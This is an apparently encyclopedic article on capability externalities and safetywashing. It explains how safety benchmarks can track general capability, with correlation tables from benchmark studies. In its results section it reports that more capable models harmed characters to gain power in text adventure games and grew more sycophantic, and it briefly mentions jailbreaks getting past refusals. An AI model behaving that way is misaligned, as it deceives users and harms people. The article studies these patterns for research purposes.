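# Capability externalities of beneficial and safety-branded AI work

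## What a capability externality is

A capability externality is a gain in the general capability of AI systems that is a side effect of work with some other stated purpose. The work might be safety research, software that defends computer networks, or a model for biologists. Suppose a team wants a chatbot to give fewer false answers, and finds that the easiest way is to teach it more facts. The chatbot gives fewer false answers, but it also does better on law exams, medical questions and other tasks that require knowledge, and other developers can copy the method.

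The term comes from economics, where an externality is an effect on people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. The standard example is smoke from a factory, but externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. Likewise, calling something a capability externality in AI means that it is a side effect, without implying that it is good or bad.

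### Basic terms

General capability is how well a model performs across many ordinary tasks, such as reasoning, knowledge, coding and planning. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which named capabilities externalities, restricts general capability to typical tasks because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all mathematically definable tasks. Under that average, there would be no general capability.

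A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school mathematics word problems. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, that a benchmark both gives information about how good models are at a task and works as an implicit competition between developers. The competition causes the problem here, because a developer who wants a higher score will use whatever method raises it with the least effort, and sometimes that method is to make the whole model more capable.

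Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no public figure exists, Ren and colleagues estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. More compute usually brings more capability, so compute is a rough second measure of capability.

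The frontier is the level of general capability that the strongest existing models have reached. A project can make one model more capable without advancing the frontier. If a university group brings a small model up to the level of last year's best, the group can do more, but probably no one else can. A published training method can advance the frontier if the leading developers adopt it.

### Differential technological development

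The worry behind the term is older than today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways in which humanity might destroy itself or permanently lose its prospects. He observed that bans on a technology don't stop everyone. If it has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, and for some technologies, such as self-replicating nanomachines loose in the natural environment, a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence the rate at which technologies arrive, and perhaps the order.

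So Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, he thought defences should be in place before many independent powers can build weapons. In biotechnology, vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics should come early, and biological warfare agents as late as possible. He counted a development as neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, unless a country one considers responsible makes it first.

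He included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, on his list of things to accelerate. He wrote that it had dangers of its own, but that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway. An early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the gap between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them. The first statement of the principle therefore included an argument for faster progress in general capability.

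Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom's paper when they ask safety researchers to improve safety "differentially", but Bostrom was mostly distinguishing between separate technologies. A funder can pay for a diagnostic kit without paying for a weaponised virus. In machine learning, the same training run often makes a model both safer and more capable. Differential progress in AI therefore means progress that improves safety or defence more than it improves general capability, and checking for it requires measuring both.

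### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the point with a chart that has general capability on one axis and a safety metric on the other. A researcher starts with model A. Model B scores higher than A on the safety metric but no higher on capability, while model C scores higher on both. C's designers have also made the model more intelligent, and this extra intelligence is the capabilities externality. Anyone who looked only at the safety metric might miss it and think B and C equally good.

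Hendrycks and Mazeika claim that B clearly improves safety, but that C's overall effect is hard to determine because more intelligence can help or hurt safety. They do not claim that C is more dangerous than A.

Plenty of real work resembles model C. Some of it starts with a capability goal, such as pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task. Pretraining makes models more accurate, and it also improves several measures of robustness that nobody was targeting. Other work starts with a safety goal, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, and people tend to rate smarter outputs highly.

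Truthfulness mixes safety with general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty. Teaching a chatbot more facts improves its accuracy instead.

### The anomaly-detection example

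An anomaly detector flags inputs that look unlike a model's normal data, so that a person can step in. For example, a system that reads chest X-rays should raise an alarm when given a photograph of a cat, not offer a diagnosis. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted detection performance for a range of image models against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. Researchers usually measure detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

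Among ordinary models, more accurate classifiers are better at detecting anomalies, although nobody trained them to do so. A team could therefore replace a weak image model with a stronger one and report progress in anomaly detection. The improvement would be real, but it would have come anyway as classifiers got better. For that reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that such a method does not make the model safer than it would be by default.

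Other methods raise detection above the line while leaving accuracy roughly unchanged, for example by making better use of the signals an existing classifier already gives. Such methods are also useful because the line, extended to perfect ImageNet accuracy, reaches an AUROC of only about 88%, so better classifiers alone would still leave detection imperfect.

This is a single task in image recognition, so it supports only the modest conclusion that a safety metric can follow capability by default and still be improved separately. Anomaly detection may also be an easy case. Ren and colleagues note that researchers in the area commonly compare methods on the same model, which rules out the swap. They left anomaly detection out of their study, along with other areas that lacked well-established benchmarks, so their results neither confirm nor undermine the 2022 plot.

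### Two standards for safety work

Hendrycks and Mazeika make two recommendations that are easy to confuse. The milder one is to improve the safety-capabilities balance, which is the level of safety relative to general capability and which they loosely describe as a ratio. The stricter one, which they offer to more cautious researchers, is to keep capability externalities close to zero.

Some invented numbers show how far apart these are.

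| | Safety score | Capability score | Safety ÷ capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Project P | 70 | 60 | 1.17 |
| Project Q | 55 | 50 | 1.10 |
| Project R | 55 | 60 | 0.92 |

Project P meets the milder standard because it improves the ratio, but it fails the stricter one because it adds ten points of capability. Project Q meets both. Project R meets neither, although its press release could truthfully announce a higher safety score than the starting model's. P ranks above Q by the ratio but below it by the near-zero test. Choosing between these rankings requires a judgment about how much harm or good ten points of capability do, which the table doesn't show.

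The ratio also has a technical weakness, because it depends on where the capability scale starts. Subtracting 40 from every capability score changes nothing about the models, but it makes the starting ratio 5 and P's ratio 3.5, so P now fails. Since most benchmark scales have no natural zero, it is probably better to apply the milder standard as the anomaly-detection plot suggests, by checking whether a model scores higher on safety than ordinary models of the same capability. If ordinary models with a capability score of 60 reach 65 on safety, P is five points above them, wherever the capability scale starts.

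Either standard requires two measurements, one of the safety goal and one of something that correlates with general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or reward in Atari games. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers, the X-Risk Sheet.

### Why an externality is not harmful by definition

A model with a better picture of the world can foresee the unwanted consequences of its actions, but it can also do more damage if its goals or its user's are harmful. A system that plans over longer periods may avoid irreversible steps, and can also carry out more difficult plans. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous agent need not be honest or kind. They add that humanity will eventually need more capable AI to reach its full potential. Ren and colleagues similarly write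 that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could cause more harm in malicious hands.

The case for the strict standard is therefore that capability gains have mixed effects, not that they are bad, and that many other people are already working on them. A safety researcher who leaves this work to others gives up little and has a clearer effect on safety.

### Safetywashing

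Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

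His definition was broader than the one above, since it covered any project that looks more helpful to safety than it is. It deliberately did not require deceit. He thought that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care.

Later writers tied the word "safetywashing" to capabilities. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists misrepresenting capability advances as safety improvements as one form of it. Ren and colleagues use the word mainly in this sense and describe three ways it happens. First, companies want to look responsible, particularly under public or regulatory pressure. Second, researchers describe their work in terms that will appeal to grantmakers. Third, and without any need for dishonesty, people label work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers as safety research by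 default, even when the same paper with different authors and a different framing would pass as ordinary capabilities research.

Scholl may not have been the first to use "safety-washing" for AI. A commenter on his post, jacquesthibs, recalled hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google before writing and had not seen much. MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI* (2018) used a related word, "machinewashing", for public relations campaigns that create an illusion of positive change. Scholl probably gave "safety-washing" its first widely read definition, though people may have been saying it for some years before.

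The analogy with greenwashing is imperfect. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions, and most people agree that lower is better. Researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe, so a charge of safetywashing can be little more than a disagreement about research strategy.

### Three questions that people often merge

A safety benchmark's scores may rise with capability. Ren and colleagues tested for this by computing a rank correlation between capability and safety scores across many existing models.

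To tell whether a piece of work itself raises capability, one needs to compare a model with and without the new method, and perhaps also to guess what other developers will do with the idea after reading about it. A benchmark's correlation with capability does not settle the question. Anomaly-detection scores rise with capability across models, yet some methods raise the score without changing accuracy. Conversely, a team studying a safety property unrelated to capability might still raise capability by publishing training code that runs fast enough that everyone adopts it.

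No test of a model can settle whether the net effect is good. That depends on how much risk the safety gain removes, whether the added capability does more harm than good, and the project's counterfactual effect, which is how much outcomes differ from what would have happened without it. If three other laboratories were about to release equally fast training code, the team's externality is a short head start. Someone who shares Bostrom's 2002 view that superintelligence should come early could accept that a project speeds up AI and count that in its favour.

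## How to measure whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability

Ren and colleagues use a calculation, rather than verbal arguments, to judge what counts as safety research. For most areas, they list the usual arguments for and against working on them but call these arguments dubious. They combine each model's results on ordinary tests into one capability score, then check whether models with higher scores also tend to do better on the safety benchmark.

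### The capability score

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues made two tables, one for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and one for 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Anyone can download these models, and the largest has 180 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis, partly because some of the tests require probabilities that are hard to get from those models.

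The columns are twelve benchmarks covering logic puzzles, common sense, everyday physics, school science, medical exams, mathematics and broader mixtures of knowledge and reasoning. None tests programming or whether a model can carry out a long task by itself.

Raw scores in different columns aren't comparable, since five points may be a lot on one benchmark and very little on another. The next step is therefore to rescale each column by subtracting its mean from every score and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Every column then has mean 0 and variance 1. A rescaled score of 1.5 means that a model scored 1.5 standard deviations above the column's mean.

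Each model is now a list of twelve numbers, or a point in a space with twelve dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising related measurements, finds the direction in which this cloud of points spreads out most. That direction is the first principal component. In practice it is a list of twelve weights, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled scores:

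capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If all twelve benchmarks correlated equally with one another, the weights would be equal and the score would rank models by their plain average. The real weights were probably nearly equal, because eleven of the twelve benchmarks correlate with the chat models' capability score at 80% or more. The exception is MATH, a set of competition problems, which correlates at 61.5%.

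Mixtral 8x22B Instruct had the highest score among the chat models, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model had the lowest, −7.56. A score of zero is the group average, so adding or removing models would shift the scores. The scores also contain some noise. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 chat model scored 0.93 and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.76, although the larger model scored higher among the base versions.

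A single score can summarize twelve benchmarks only if results on them mostly rise and fall together. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain about a fifth of the variance by chance in a table of this size.

### The correlation with safety scores

The same models then take the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues first make sure that a higher score always means a safer model, for instance by counting the attacks that fail instead of those that succeed. Then they compute Spearman's rank correlation between safety and capability scores, and this is the capabilities correlation. It uses only the order of the models. If there are no ties, the formula is

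ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose five models take two invented safety tests, one of honesty and one of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. On each test, the model with the lowest score gets rank 1.

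| Model | Capability rank | Honesty rank | d² | Jailbreak rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 26 |

For honesty, the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which Ren and colleagues would write as 90%. For jailbreaks, it is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A developer could rank higher on honesty just by making a more capable model, but that would not obviously help with jailbreaks.

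Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, though. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, 41 give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so the jailbreak result could easily be due to chance. Only five rankings give 0.9 or higher.

### Training compute and slope

Ren and colleagues also correlate safety benchmark scores with training compute, which they take from published figures or estimate as 6 × parameters × tokens. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This second correlation is useful because a multiple-choice safety benchmark might correlate with other multiple-choice benchmarks because some models handle the format better, and training compute doesn't depend on test format. However, compute and the capability score correlate at 96.5% among the base models, so a benchmark that tracks one will nearly always track the other, and the two correlations shouldn't count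 as independent evidence.

Neither correlation measures how much a safety score changes. If scores rise from 71.0 to 71.9 in exact order of capability, the rank correlation is perfect, but the difference is too small to present as a safety breakthrough. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, the number of points the safety score gains per unit of capability score. They consider a benchmark most useful for safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high. They give a cutoff for low correlations but none for slopes, so judging the slope is partly subjective.

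### How high is high?

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for interpreting a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Among the chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Ren and colleagues consider a safety benchmark with a correlation in that range not very distinct from a capability benchmark, and they call any correlation below 40% low.

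The 67.5% figure is closely related to the variance explained by the first component. If every pair of twelve benchmarks correlates at r, the first component explains (1 + 11r)/12 of the variance. For r = 0.675, this is 70.2%, almost exactly the reported share.

Comparing a safety benchmark's capabilities correlation with the correlations between individual capability benchmarks is slightly too strict, because the capabilities correlation is measured against a summary of twelve benchmarks. A summary averages out the quirks of individual tests, so benchmarks correlate better with it than with each other. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the chat models' summary score at 83% on average, partly because each is included in that score. A safety benchmark at 67.5% is therefore less like a capability benchmark than the correlations between individual benchmarks suggest, though still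 fairly like one.

The 40% line is easier to defend. With 26 chat models, a benchmark unrelated to general capability would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% only one time in twenty, so values below the line are hard to distinguish from zero. Even if the models were independent draws, a measured correlation of 60% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 25% to 80%. The models are not independent, because eight of the 26 are Qwen-1.5 in different sizes.

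### What a high correlation leaves open

A high capabilities correlation doesn't show that work on the benchmark makes models more capable. Children with larger vocabularies tend to be better at arithmetic, but drilling them on vocabulary won't raise their arithmetic marks.

The charge of safetywashing doesn't depend on the causal claim. If a safety score rises with capability, a company can train a bigger model and announce that it is safer, regardless of what the researchers working on that benchmark do.

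A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still measure something worth having. An AI system that misreads fewer drug labels will harm fewer patients, even if it improved only because the model became more capable overall. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety property can improve with scale, but they infer that researchers should then work on something else, since future models will have more of the property anyway. This seems right if the improvement comes soon enough. But if hospitals are using the system now and the property won't be adequate for two more generations of models, improving it sooner still prevents harm.

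A safety benchmark may even correlate highly with capability because safety research succeeded. Suppose every developer adopts a defence against jailbreaks that works better on larger models. Resistance to jailbreaks will then rise with capability. Ren and colleagues would welcome this, and they want people to judge new safety techniques partly by whether they tie safety to scale. But the benchmark would then have the same high correlation as one that had measured general knowledge all along, and only someone who knew its history could tell the two apart.

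Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with general capability does not prove that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero.

### How much depends on the choice of models

Some benchmarks' capabilities correlations differ between base and chat models. In half of BBQ, a test of social bias, the questions don't give enough information for an answer. The capabilities correlation for this half is 30.8% among the base models and −37.3% among the chat models. For CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, it is −31.6% among the base models and 28.5% among the chat models. All four values are within the range that chance could produce, so the changes of sign may not mean much. The change is harder to dismiss for IFEval, which tests whether models obey precise instructions such as a word limit. Its correlation is 16.6% among the base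 models and 57.8% among the chat models. Base models haven't been trained to follow instructions, so it is plausible that their scores reflect something else.

The correlation also depends on the range of capability among the models tested. In the five-model example, the least capable model scores higher on honesty than the second least capable, so testing only those two would give a correlation of −1. Scores will tend to correlate strongly with size across models from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, but the correlations may be much weaker among leading models of similar capability. Correlations can also be stronger among newer models. Ren and colleagues think that some older robustness benchmarks measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models but no longer do. They recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change, and all their models date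 from 2024 or earlier.

### Holding the model fixed

If two teams apply their methods to the same starting model, neither can score higher by starting from a stronger one. Comparing their scores still won't show whether a method makes the model more capable, but testing the model's capabilities before and after applying the method will. This comes closer to measuring an externality than any correlation across models does.

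The choice of metric can matter less under such a rule. Calibration is an example. The Brier score, a common measure of it, averages the squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true, and lower is better. One can split it into two terms, shown here for the simple case in which each answer is right or wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

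Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the model gets more answers confidently right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. A developer could therefore get a better Brier score by building a better-informed model, without improving calibration.

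When two calibration methods are applied to the same model and leave its answers unchanged, most of the difference in their Brier scores comes from calibration, so Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may be fair for that comparison. When they compared different models, they found that the Brier score was nearly a measure of accuracy. They recommend RMS calibration error, the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, for both kinds of comparison.

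Ren and colleagues argue that a benchmark should itself control for capability, because rules about how to use it erode once it becomes popular. Early research on corrupted images, such as those with added blur or noise, proposed scores that adjusted for a model's accuracy on ordinary images, but later work gradually returned to unadjusted scores. BBQ includes questions whose text settles the answer as a contrast to its ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind has reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric.

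These cases are good evidence about public leaderboards and company announcements, but weaker evidence against the fixed-model comparison as a research method, which works for anyone who follows it. The rule sometimes lasts, as it has in anomaly detection. A funder who can require a before-and-after test of the same model needs the capabilities correlation less than someone who can only read press releases.

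### Measuring general capability in 2026

The twelve capability benchmarks were already becoming outdated in 2024. In a supplementary test, GPT-4o scored 100% on COPA, a test of common-sense cause and effect, and 95.8% on PIQA, which covers everyday physics. Benchmarks this easy can hardly distinguish between stronger models. Newer benchmarks can, but few models have been tested on both old and new ones, and the method of Ren and colleagues needs a score for every model on every benchmark.

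Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this with an equation that works on a table full of gaps:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that determines how sharply scores on b rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the predicted score is 88% for a model two units above the difficulty and 27% for a model one unit below.

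A computer starts from rough guesses and adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The equation doesn't set a zero point or a unit for capability, so Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. GPT-4o's estimated capability was 1.77, for which the equation predicts a WinoGrande score of about 85%, close to the 84.5% that Ren and colleagues had measured.

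The original GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The score of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates Gemini 3 Pro's score at about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so the true order of models a few points apart may be the reverse of their order by score.

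Anthropic has an internal version of the index. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on a statistics blog, the company used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for previous launches, and all the scores on its new chart changed slightly.

Such an index would in most respects be a better basis for a capabilities correlation, since it covers more models and harder tasks. The size of a unit depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. This doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it does affect the slope and any estimate of how many points a model's safety is above what its capability would predict.

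### Prediction loss as an alternative

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues for comparing models by how well they predict text they haven't seen, which requires no benchmark questions. The measure is pretraining loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

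OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on unseen code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Loss does not measure a large part of what makes current models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports some of his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index. GPT-4.5 has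 a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to guess, so the loss per token looks lower for the same understanding of the text. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem, but companies could still cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it never produces the letter Z.

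Pachocki wants limits on training and suggests basing them on loss and other measurements. Loss alone would be a poor replacement for a capability score when testing safety benchmarks. If scores on a safety benchmark rose mainly because reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning, they would hardly correlate with loss, and the benchmark would wrongly appear independent of capability.

The estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens has the same limitation, because it counts only pretraining. Compute also predicts capability less well than it did among the models of 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates for individual model families imply anything from no change to a fiftyfold fall. Ranking old and new models together by compute will therefore put many of them in the wrong order. According to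 Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

### Is one factor still enough?

For simplicity, Ho and colleagues use a single number to represent a model's capability, though they acknowledge that it doesn't capture everything a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The number also predicts the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time people need for them, better than most single benchmarks do.

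However, the errors have a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also discuss an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found a second component he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Together, the two components explain most of the variance in benchmark scores.

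This matters for safety benchmarks because a single general capability score can miss a specialised skill. For example, models built for programming would do well on a test of whether coding agents leave security holes in the software they write, including some models with middling general scores. The capabilities correlation might then be 35%, which counts as low, even though progress on the test was mostly progress in programming. Comparing the test with a coding score as well would reveal this. But there is a limit to how many such comparisons are useful, because with 26 models and a dozen capability factors, some combination of factors would match almost any safety score by chance.

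A single factor is probably enough to tell whether a benchmark rises across a wide range of models, from small to large or from old to new. It is less reliable at the frontier. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale of Ho and colleagues, which is less than five months of progress at the usual rate. When models are that close, their order depends heavily on which capabilities the index includes. Any claim that one of them is safer than expected for its capability also depends heavily on that choice.

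## What the benchmark studies found

Ren and colleagues carried out the first large study of how safety benchmarks relate to general capability, and concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked it. The exact figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have long surpassed. The table gives the capabilities correlation for the main benchmarks in each area. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

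| Area | Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| | Chatbot Arena | Which of two replies users prefer | 62.1% | – |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
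| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| | Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous half | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | 30.8% |
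| Older robustness tests | ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen to fool models | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | Language tasks with misleading edits | 65.5% | – |
| Jailbreak resistance | Human-written jailbreaks | Not complying with harmful requests | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| | TAP | The same, with prompts written by a model | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| | GCG | The same, with computed strings of text | −28.4% | −61.5% |
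| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −92.5% |
| | WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −88.4% |

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Researchers test these methods with GPQA and QuALITY, but the figures above only measure how many questions the models answered correctly by themselves, so it is unsurprising that the two datasets look like capability benchmarks. Developers have since adopted GPQA as one.

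### Knowing what is right and doing it

Most of the high correlations come from tests with an answer key. ETHICS describes everyday situations and tests whether a model recognises what most people would consider wrong. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A model that has learned more from its training data will usually do better on both. MT-Bench has no answer key. Instead, a language model grades the replies by criteria meant to match people's preferences, and people prefer competent replies.

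MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure a model's behaviour. In MACHIAVELLI, the model plays text adventure games in which it can gain power or reach its goals by harming other characters. More capable models did somewhat worse, but scores differed little between models, so the −49.9% correlation reflects a consistent order more than a large change in behaviour. Sycophancy also got worse with capability, by almost the same amount in base and chat models, so chatbot training can't be the only cause.

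Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of ethical behaviour may not, but they warn readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring. The warning seems right, since correlations can differ even within a benchmark. The part of ETHICS about duties has a 38.8% correlation with capability among chat models, below their 40% threshold for a low correlation, while the part about utilitarian judgments has a 75.0% correlation.

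TruthfulQA also has a version in which models write their own answers. Its correlation with capability depends on how the answers are scored and which type of model is tested. Among chat models, the correlation is 32.8% when the score counts only whether answers are true. But a model can avoid saying anything false by answering "I have no comment" to every question. When the score also counts how many answers are informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%. Among base models, the correlation is higher for truth alone (74.7%) than for the combined score (49.6%).

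The robustness results are harder to explain. AdvGLUE takes language tasks and adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences designed to mislead a model. The unedited tasks correlated with capability at 61.7%, so making them adversarial did not separate them from capability. Robustness tests for image models also gave contrasting results. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, correlated at 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Resistance to PGD, an attack that computes tiny changes to an image, correlated at −41.8%, but Ren and colleagues ran this test on a different group of models, which had been trained to resist such attacks.

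These results suggest that fixed adversarial tests may be more prone to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. That difference can't fully explain the results for language models, because the jailbreak prompts were also prepared in advance rather than fitted to each model. How the tests define success probably matters more. A model passes AdvGLUE by giving the right answer despite a distraction, but to pass a jailbreak test it only has to avoid doing what the prompt asks.

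### What a negative correlation means

A strong negative value means the safety ranking is close to the reverse of the capability ranking. WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Wrong answers count as safe. More capable models answer more questions correctly on nearly every subject, including these, so their safety scores are lower. If right answers raised the score instead, the correlations for chat models would be between 81% and 88%, and WMDP would look like a general knowledge test.

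Ren and colleagues nevertheless do not consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, because a developer cannot raise the score by making a model more capable. A larger model will score worse unless someone removes the hazardous knowledge or stops the model from sharing it. If a new model is both more capable and scored as safer than the last, separate safety work has probably succeeded.

This argument works only if one knows how capable the models are. A company could also get a good WMDP score by releasing a weak model. And a good score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of their 1,000 WMDP questions. It may well know many of the answers, so someone who gets past the refusals might still obtain them.

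Jailbreak resistance fell strongly with capability among base models but only weakly among chat models. Base models are not trained to refuse requests, so the more capable ones probably just do the harmful task better. Developers train chat models to refuse, with varying success, which weakens the correlation. With 26 chat models, the correlations for human-written jailbreaks and GCG are small enough to be due to chance.

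The cybersecurity tests in CyberSecEval 2 also correlate with capability in different directions. Among chat models, capability correlated at −85.8% with how often a model suggested safe code, but at 40.4% with how often it responded safely to requests for help with cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues conclude from such results that higher capability can improve many safety scores without lowering the overall risk. For example, a model that scores higher on ETHICS than its predecessor will usually also know more about weapons.

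### Two measures of calibration

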